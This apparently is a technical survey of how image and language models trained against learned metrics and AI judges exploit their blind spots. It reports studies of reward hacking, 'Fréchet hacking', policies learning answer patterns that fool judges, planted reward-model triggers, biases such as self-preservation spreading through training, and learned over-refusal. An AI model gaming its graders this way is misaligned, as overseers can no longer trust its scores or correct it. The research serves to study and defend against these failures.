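Nearly all AI judges share some biases, and no choice of panel members will remove them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A panel of judges from different model families has the same limitation when it checks a model during training.

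Disagreement within even a highly correlated panel can show where human review is most needed. On Kohli's first task, the majority answer was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of those on which at least one disagreed. Reviewing only the disputed items would still miss the 29 on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

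## Image generators trained against learned metrics

When people use a metric only to compare finished generators, a blind spot matters only if one of the generators has the flaw that the metric misses. Training a generator on the metric is riskier because every update moves the generator toward higher scores, and some changes that raise the score make the images worse.

### How optimization turns a blind spot into damage

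In the earlier two-feature example, people valued an image by adding its structure to its look, but the evaluator's score was the look plus only a tenth of the structure. Suppose a generator can gain one unit of look by giving up two units of structure. The score then changes by 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, and the value to people by 1 − 2 = −1. Starting from image A, training can make this trade four times:

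| Trades made | Structure | Look | Score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 6.9 | 15 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7.7 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9.3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 10.1 | 11 |

Whether such a trade does harm depends on how much structure the image loses for each unit of look it gains. If it loses less than one unit, both the score and the image's value to people rise. If it loses between one and ten units, the score still rises but the image gets worse.

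The amount of structure lost per unit of look gained is unlikely to stay fixed, because the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose instead that the generator can make any image for which the squares of look and structure add up to at most 117, the total for image A. At A, a small gain in look reduces structure by only two-thirds as much, so training improves the image at first. The image's value peaks at 15.3, when look and structure are both about 7.6. But the score keeps rising until look reaches 10.8 and structure has dropped to 1.1, by which point the value has fallen to 11.8.

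Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result for scores that omit an attribute. In their model, all the attributes that people care about compete for a limited resource. If optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimizer could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resource on one that the score includes. In their example, a recommendation system optimizes two of four things that people value, and total value rises at first and then falls.

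The proof assumes that the attributes compete and that optimization runs to the end. Image generators can often improve look and structure together, and developers can stop training early, so the result describes a risk rather than an inevitable outcome.

Some flaws, such as a warped chair, don't change an image's score. Training against the metric may leave such a flaw in place, or make it more common because it tends to accompany something that does raise the score. Other flaws raise the score themselves, and longer training will tend to produce more of them.

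### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

Every step of the FID formula is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to a generated image would change the FID. But a reliable estimate of the covariance of 2,048 features takes far more than 2,048 images, and a training step usually uses about a thousand at most. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on FID computed from single batches of 1,024 images, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

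Their method, FD-loss, published in April 2026, estimates the distance from many images but adjusts the generator using only a few. One version stores the features of the last 50,000 generated images, replacing the oldest whenever a new batch arrives. It computes the distance over the whole store but sends gradients, which tell the generator how to change, only through the current batch. Another version keeps running averages instead:

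$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the generated features and $\beta$ is 0.999, so each batch shifts the mean only slightly. The method updates the average products of pairs of features in the same way and computes the covariance from them. The only information it uses about the real photographs is a mean and covariance calculated in advance.

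With running averages, the same generator's FID fell to 0.81. The largest generators reached 0.72, far below the 1.68 of real validation photographs. In a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, people still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator tested, which had an FID of 0.77.

FD-loss works with any network, so Yang and colleagues could train the same generator on different networks and compare the results. Their six-network score is the average ratio of the generator's distance to that of real validation photographs, which therefore score 1. None of the generators below trained on CLIP, which makes it a held-out evaluator, one that gives no training signal and only checks progress:

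| Network used in training | FID | Ratio with CLIP | Six-network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP 2 made FID worse but improved the other two measures. Yang and colleagues judged that these generators drew objects with better structure than the one with the lowest FID. The human votes covered only generators trained on three networks together, so their claim about single networks depends on sample images and other learned metrics. Still, only the network changed between these runs, so the differences between the generators come from the networks' features.

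The results also suggest that training on a flawed metric can improve a generator, since a metric that misses many flaws can still help to correct the ones it detects. Training on Inception-v3 alone improved the distance on all six networks, including the five not used in training, and Yang and colleagues found that the images looked better. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026), which applies FD-loss to a different generator, also reports consistent improvements.

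Yang and colleagues retrained JiT, a family of generators that normally take many steps per image, to produce an image in one step. Trained against Inception-v3 alone, the largest JiT reached an FID of 0.72, but its six-network score was 10.18, worse than the original many-step version's 7.66. Generating in one step doesn't explain the worse score, because a one-step version trained against three networks scored 2.65.

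Before retraining, a one-step JiT produced almost nothing recognizable, with an FID of 292 for the middle-sized version, so it had to learn much more from the metric than a generator that already worked in one step. This may be why the gaps in Inception-v3's features did more harm to JiT.

### Fréchet hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score a model is trained on without improving what the score was meant to measure. Yang and colleagues deliberately caused it by training a generator on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. One of these was the Inception Score, which is high when Inception-v3 assigns each image to a category with high confidence and the images cover many categories. The generator scored 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from the original 3.31 to 2.09. But the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural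 colors, and the six-network score worsened, rising to 50.66.

Gao and colleagues named this problem "Fréchet hacking" in August 2026. They added a single noise pattern to all the images, which damaged them but improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They kept the generator frozen, so the noise alone caused the improvement. However, they searched for the pattern directly, and ordinary training might never produce it.

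Gao and colleagues therefore followed the training of a small JiT generator on Inception-v3. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. A developer watching only FID would have seen an improvement. The rise in the CLIP distance suggests that the images got worse, but they didn't confirm this with human ratings. Inception-only training had already given JiT models poor six-network scores.

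Some declines late in training come from failing to optimize the score rather than from hacking it. When Gao and colleagues trained the same generator for longer against three networks, its six-network score worsened from 5.53 to 7.70, but its FID also worsened, from 1.00 to 1.71. FID was part of the training signal, so the decline was at least partly a failure of optimization.

A more capable network doesn't fully solve the problem. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, trained a generator on DINOv2 alone, with a formula that doesn't reduce the features to a mean and covariance. On a scale where real validation photographs score 1.00, the generator's distance from real images fell from 1.81 to 1.01, so by this measure its images were almost as good as real photographs. The lizards it generated became hard to tell from photographs,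 but the typewriters still had implausible keyboards.

DINOv2's features may not be the reason the score failed to penalize the typewriter flaw. The score is computed over a whole set of images, and typewriters are just one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Even if the features record the faulty keys clearly, correcting the keys would hardly change the total distance.

### What four rewards did to a text-to-image model

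Reinforcement learning usually scores images one at a time, so a flaw can't disappear into an average over thousands of pictures. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues published a study of this kind of training with Janus-Pro, a model that generates images from text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps in each of four reward settings:

| Reward | What it scores | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
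| Human Preference Score v2 (HPS) | Predicted human preference | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | Whether the requested objects are present | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model | Whether the image fits the prompt | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both preference and objects | More balanced progress, but still oversaturated |

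Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. Training with HPS raised scores for attractiveness but lowered those for matching the prompt, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training with the detector or ORM raised scores for matching the prompt but lowered those for attractiveness and image quality.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar effects in diffusion models. Preference rewards led to recurring styles and colors, and rewards based on checkable requirements led to missing or simplified backgrounds. A penalty for moving away from the original model mostly slowed these changes. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their images showed similar problems.

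In all four settings, Hong and colleagues also found structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably discouraged these artifacts. The examples alone don't show that training caused them, because the original model may have produced them too.

Other results in the study suggest that the effect depends on how good the model already was. GPT-4o graded the realism of images on a separate benchmark:

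| Reward | Realism, 1-billion-parameter model | Realism, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 |

Realism rose in every setting for the smaller model, but for the larger one it fell with HPS and with Grounding DINO. This fits the idea that flawed rewards help at first, while easy improvements remain, and later do harm, although two model sizes are too few to confirm it. GPT-4o may have missed some of the artifacts, since AI judges often overlook flaws in pictures.

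### Rewards that ignore or favor flawed images

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the rewards respond to artifacts at all. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt, and compared the scores. To calculate accuracy, they counted a tie as half a correct answer:

| Evaluator | What it scores | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
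|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 67.6% |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and fit to the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65.3% |
| Grounding DINO | Requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58.2% |
| ORM | Fit to the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56.2% |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51.5% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Attractiveness | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% |
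| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6% |

Grounding DINO, ORM and HPS have similar accuracy, where random guessing would give 50%. Grounding DINO and ORM gave the clean and flawed images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, so they mostly failed to penalize artifacts. HPS never gave a tie, but it scored the flawed image higher almost half the time. In one pair, Grounding DINO gave both images 0.4 and ORM gave both 1.0, while HPS gave the clean image 0.329 and the flawed one 0.336.

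MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in more than half of the 202 pairs. Random guessing would pick the clean image in 87 to 115 of those pairs about 95% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain their results. Using either one as a training reward could therefore encourage artifacts, but Hong and colleagues didn't do this.

The two images in a pair could also differ in color or composition. If the images with artifacts happened to be more colorful, an evaluator could favor them for their color alone. A generator might still learn to produce such images, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the artifact. Adding an artifact to an otherwise unchanged image would isolate it.

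### Inherited fault or missing goal?

The rewards in the four settings have different backbones. HPS is based on CLIP, ORM is based on a vision-language model, and Grounding DINO is an object detector. If all of them fail to penalize artifacts, their backbones may all encode structure poorly, or perhaps nobody trained these evaluators to penalize bad structure.

The simpler explanation for Grounding DINO and ORM is that they were not meant to judge whether objects are well formed. A good detector should recognize a chair even if one leg is bent, and a picture of a warped racket still fits a prompt for a racket. Giving a distorted image the same score as an intact one can therefore be correct for what these evaluators measure, but it is a mistake to treat that score as a measure of the whole image.

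Some backbones also contain more information about artifacts than the usual scores reflect. *ArtifactLens* (2026) left pretrained vision-language models unchanged and built a system around them using a few hundred labeled examples per type of artifact. The models did poorly on their own, but the system gave the best results on five benchmarks of flawed human anatomy. Hong and colleagues built their artifact judge without retraining Qwen2.5-VL, by rewording the question they gave it, and the judge scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

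Detecting that an image is flawed is easier than identifying the flaw. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tested 20 vision-language models with questions about visible artifacts. The best model flagged 99.37% of the flawed images but answered all four questions about the artifact correctly for only 53.26%. Models that readily flagged artifacts also tended to report them in clean images. A model can therefore correctly judge an image to be flawed because of a misleading cue, and a generator trained on that judgment might learn to remove the cue instead of the flaw.

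HPS is the harder case, because its developers fitted it to human choices and people generally dislike extra limbs. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes an earlier detector that recognizes images from many generators using only a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features. CLIP therefore encodes some traces of artificial images, but these could be subtle textures rather than misshapen objects. Fitting new readouts to the features of CLIP and HPS, using pairs of images that differ only in an artifact, would help show whether the fault lies in the features or in how HPS uses them.

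## Language models trained against AI graders

An AI judge may wrongly accept many kinds of bad answer, but these errors do no harm in training if the policy never produces such answers. To predict what a policy will learn from a judge, one therefore has to know what errors the judge makes, which of them the policy will encounter, and whether it will carry them over to new questions.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

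Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model's score diverges from true quality as a language model is optimized against it. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored its responses.

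The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The true score then followed

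$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results, while a larger policy opened up almost the same gap between the two scores as a smaller one.

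*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found a similar rise and fall when they trained policies directly on preferences, without a reward model. But these curves show only the total loss of quality, not the flaws that caused it. They could also miss inherited blind spots, because the large and small reward models in the 2022 experiments were all built on GPT-3. If they had all inherited the same blind spot, the policy could have exploited it without lowering the "true" score.

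### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, the evaluator gives each one a reward $r_i$, and each response gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a judge grades eight responses to a prompt, giving each a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. If it accepts only one, that response has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts seven, each of them has an advantage of 0.35. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

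*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages on prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of eight answers, a wrongly accepted answer counts for about seven times as much when it is the only one the judge accepts as when the judge accepts seven.

### Predicting which flaw the policy exploits first

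In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict, before training, which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved math problems, and an AI judge compared each answer with the correct one. They studied 14 patterns of answers without real content, which some judges accept as correct even when shown the right answer.

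Their prediction uses a pattern's exposure, which is how often the policy produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Each training step had 256 responses, so exposure times 256 is the expected number of rewarded flaws per step. Here are four made-up patterns:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Share the judge accepts | Rewarded flaws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
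| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| B | 1% | 2% | 0.05 |
| C | 0.3% | 95% | 0.7 |
| D | 4% | 15% | 1.5 |

C fools the judge most easily, and the policy produces D most often, but A earns rewards fastest. B would earn only about 15 rewards in a 300-step run.

The 14 real patterns appeared in only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses, too few for training to amplify within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which they had replaced with the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. They measured exposure before each run, then trained with GRPO using the judge's verdict as the only reward.

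The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of the runs had no planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited if it rose by more than 5 percentage points among the policy's test answers, counting only wrong answers that the judge accepted. This happened in 12 runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-acceptance rate in 6, and the highest production rate in 2. In 5 of the 12, like pattern A, it led on neither rate.

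False acceptance alone still predicted well whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.937 at separating exploited patterns from the others, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Combining false acceptance with the production rate mattered more for predicting which pattern came first.

Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take off. The exploited patterns had been rewarded 234 to 804 times by then, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before takeoff. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted predicts that pattern A would take off at about step 90.

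They then planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. But it is measured on the policy before training, so it doesn't predict what happens after the first pattern is exploited. In three of the six runs, the other pattern later took over because the judge accepted it more often.

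### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. It did not occur in any of the 12 runs on easier problems, although some patterns had high exposure there too.

GRPO's advantage offers an explanation. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses and a share $f$ of those with a given pattern, the pattern's average advantage is roughly proportional to

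$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 21% of all responses to hard problems and about 64% of all responses to easy ones. For pattern A, with $f$ at 60%, the formula gives +0.96 on hard problems and −0.08 on easy ones, so training would favor the pattern on hard problems and slightly discourage it on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

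### An accurate judge that was easier to exploit

One of the judges, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, is a version of another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, that its developers fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and the original model in only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which introduced most of the 14 patterns, had already reported that a policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original.

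The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. An accuracy test doesn't reveal this difference if the policy's ordinary answers rarely contain such patterns.

Fine-tuning is the likely reason one judge was so much easier to fool than the other, since both started from the same network. But Lyu and colleagues also gave the judges different instructions, and only the fine-tuned one saw the original question.

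All these results come from one small policy with planted flaws, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. A larger policy might produce patterns that nobody has listed. The flaws may also be disappearing from newer judges. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the 14 patterns, one on 1.5% of problems and the other on 0.4%. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it because the expected exposure was too low.

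### Wrong answers that look right

A well-written solution with one false step is harder to filter out than an answer with no content, and Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training can produce many such solutions. In Zhou's self-play setup, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers to school math problems, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

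The model did so poorly because Zhou made it answer without writing out its reasoning. Its many wrong answers made a large gap possible, since a judge can only wrongly accept answers that are wrong. When the model could write out its full reasoning, it started at 84% correct, and the gap was only 9 percentage points.

Zhou then had other models judge the same policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The share they accepted was:

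| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

The policy had trained only against its own judge, but its new errors also fooled models from other families, which a flaw specific to the Qwen backbone can't explain. Part of the effect may still be specific to the Qwen family, because the increase was larger for the Qwen judges than for Gemma and Llama, although Gemma had less room to rise.

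Changing the procedure had a much larger effect than changing the judge. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only asked it to recompute the solution. Both tests used the same model, so its backbone could find the right answers. By the tests of inheritance, most of this blind spot comes from the readout, which is how the judge reaches its verdict.

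### Which errors spread to new questions

If a policy memorizes one wrong answer that a judge accepts, the error affects only that question. The damage is greater if the policy learns a general rule about what the judge accepts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, separated these cases in 814 training runs. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

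Wrong verdicts about single answers hardly carried over to new questions. In one test, the grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a fixed but meaningless rule. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, which is what chance would give. Correct verdicts had little effect on new questions either, where a grader's knowledge of the right answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

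Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse a whole kind of question after a strict judge rejected its correct answers to a few of them. Before training, it correctly named the capitals of 187 former states in a test set, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included 12 other questions about former states that it answered correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 test questions, while it still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased the answers.

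To check that the 12 verdicts were the cause, the researchers reused a judge's verdicts on the training questions and changed only those 12. At a less strict setting, Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The policy also refused most of the questions about former states' capitals where the judge would have accepted an answer.

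A grader's preference for a certain form of answer also generalizes. When a grader favored long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance explain that the grader is absent when the policy answers a new question, so the policy can use only what it can detect, such as the kind of question or the form of its own answer.

Policies don't always exaggerate a grader's bias. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes reward models with a planted preference for certain responses whenever a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the preference measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward models, but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the trained policies. The reward model figures are differences in reward and the policy figures are differences in behavior, so their ratios, 17% and 23%, are only a rough guide to how much of the bias the policies learned.

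Yue and Vance's result covers only short factual answers. They tried to repeat it on a task about refusing requests, but the judges' wrong rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so they couldn't determine whether the result holds there.

### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

When a judge grades with a rubric, the policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met. The score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two sources of error separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026).

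One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The training evaluator, whose scores served as the reward, was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three held-out judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training evaluator had newly credited since the last one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three held-out judges rejected:

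| Training evaluator | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

According to the held-out judges, most of the policy's apparent progress late in training with GPT-4o-mini was not real. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, this policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap.

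The remaining exploitation with GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret. In a separate check, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and science experts about as well as each of the three held-out judges did, so some of the disputed criteria may be mistakes by the held-out judges. But a criterion counts as exploitation only if all three judges reject it, so the measure leaves out any error that even one of them shares with the training evaluator.

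GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the errors were of much the same kinds. Both models gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for claims the answer never stated, and for being on roughly the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to suggest that the errors come from checking rubrics in general, not from one model's blind spots. But OpenAI made both evaluators, so they may have been trained similarly.

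To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three held-out judges compare the untrained model to the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

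The rubric gave 90.2% of its weight to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% to criteria that reward it for being correct or leaving something out. A longer answer could therefore gain credit for each extra detail with little risk of losing any. This flaw is in the judge's instructions, so a better backbone would not remove it.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions Mahmoud and colleagues gave the judges. For judging without a rubric, they told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it directly penalizes the habits that the rubric had encouraged. No humans compared the two sets of answers, and each setting had only one training run.

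### Biases that accompany good answers

A policy can also pick up a bad habit because the habit tends to appear in its better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding biases to a judge. The judge gave a bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and they used a copy without the bonus to track real progress.

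The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, and did so soonest when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. Exploitation began at steps 68 and 116 when the ratios were 1.02 and 1.09, and at steps 478 and 460 when they were 0.53 and 0.57. This fits the idea of exposure, because ordinary training makes good answers more common, along with any feature that tends to occur in them.

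In *Alignment Tampering* (May 2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found that a bias can grow even if the grader doesn't favor it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time.

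Answers that mentioned "AI" were usually better, so they were usually preferred. In 41.21% of the preference pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, and in 0.12%, only the rejected one did. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the keyword itself, and scored the answer containing it higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

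Hahm and colleagues then replaced it with four reward models that other developers had trained, all of which preferred matched answers without the keyword. They used these models to pick the best of up to 16 answers, and the keyword still became more common as the number of answers grew. To see why, suppose that half the answers are good and contain the keyword, and the other half are poor and don't. A reward model that picks the best of four will choose an answer with the keyword whenever there is at least one, which has a probability of $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. A penalty for the keyword won't change this if it is smaller than the difference in quality.

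The keyword did not spread when Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer about equally good, but its share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% when the answers differed slightly in quality. The effect was similar for more worrying biases, including sexism, brand promotion and a desire for self-preservation.

A bias in a trained model therefore does not by itself show that its grader has a blind spot. Each of these four reward models gave every answer a defensible score. The fault was in the policy, which produced no good answers without the keyword. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created this link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They also used the four outside reward models only to pick among finished answers, not to train a policy.

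A biased grader did pass its bias to two ordinary models that lacked the planted link. After training on rewards that favored the keyword, they went from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%. The grader's bias came from the preference data, though, not from the reward model's backbone.

### The missing link to the backbone

A policy acquires a blind spot from a grader's backbone only if the backbone causes an error in the grader and training passes that error on to the policy. Researchers have good evidence for each step separately, but they haven't traced a single blind spot through both.

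Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, comes close to comparing backbones. Wang trained the same small Qwen2.5 policy against fixed judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families, then measured how much more often each judge accepted wrong answers as the policy's errors became more convincing. On a scale where 0 means no more false acceptance than at the start and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer, the results were 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and 0.85 for OLMo 2.

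The Qwen judge was fooled least, though it should have been fooled most if sharing a backbone family made a judge easier to fool. It was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, and across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, more accurate judges were generally fooled less. The three families differ in both pretraining and later training, so the comparison can't isolate the backbone's effect.

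Judges that share a backbone would make a better test. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) reports that General-Verifier is built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is also the base of another judge that Lyu and colleagues tested. But the two judges differed in both instructions and training, so any similarity or difference in their errors would be hard to explain.

Yue and Vance found that judges from four developers rejected many of the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. This may be because the judges were pretrained on similar text, in which former states probably appear less often than present-day ones. Nobody has checked whether the judges' base models already tended to treat these answers as wrong.

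The evidence is better for reward models. Christian and colleagues showed that a bias in the base model can survive preference training, but they didn't train a policy on the resulting rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues gave more direct evidence by showing that errors from pretraining affected which summaries their reward models scored highest, but they didn't identify the errors.

A direct test would start with two base models that differ in a known blind spot. Researchers would turn both into reward models using the same preference data, train copies of one policy against each, and have people check whether only one of the policies develops the flaw.

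## How to find a blind spot

Researchers have to find a blind spot before they can run such an experiment. The easiest way is to edit outputs and check how the score changes. More demanding methods need a second evaluator, the logs of a training run or human judgments.

### Edits that should and should not lower the score

A perturbation test changes an output in a known way and checks whether the score changes as it should. Putting a wrong date into a correct biography should lower its score, while changing "12 March" to "March 12" should not. The test needs both kinds of edit, because an evaluator that marks down every edited text would pass a test containing only errors, and one that never changes its score would pass a test containing only harmless edits.

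Mahmoud and colleagues compared several possible training evaluators with the majority verdict of three stronger judges. The evaluators had to decide whether medical answers met the criteria in a rubric:

| Evaluator | Agreed with the majority | Wrongly gave credit | Wrongly withheld credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
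| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of all criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly withheld credit least often, so it would have come first in a test that used only criteria the answers really met. But it also wrongly gave credit on more than a third of all criteria, and a policy could learn to exploit that.

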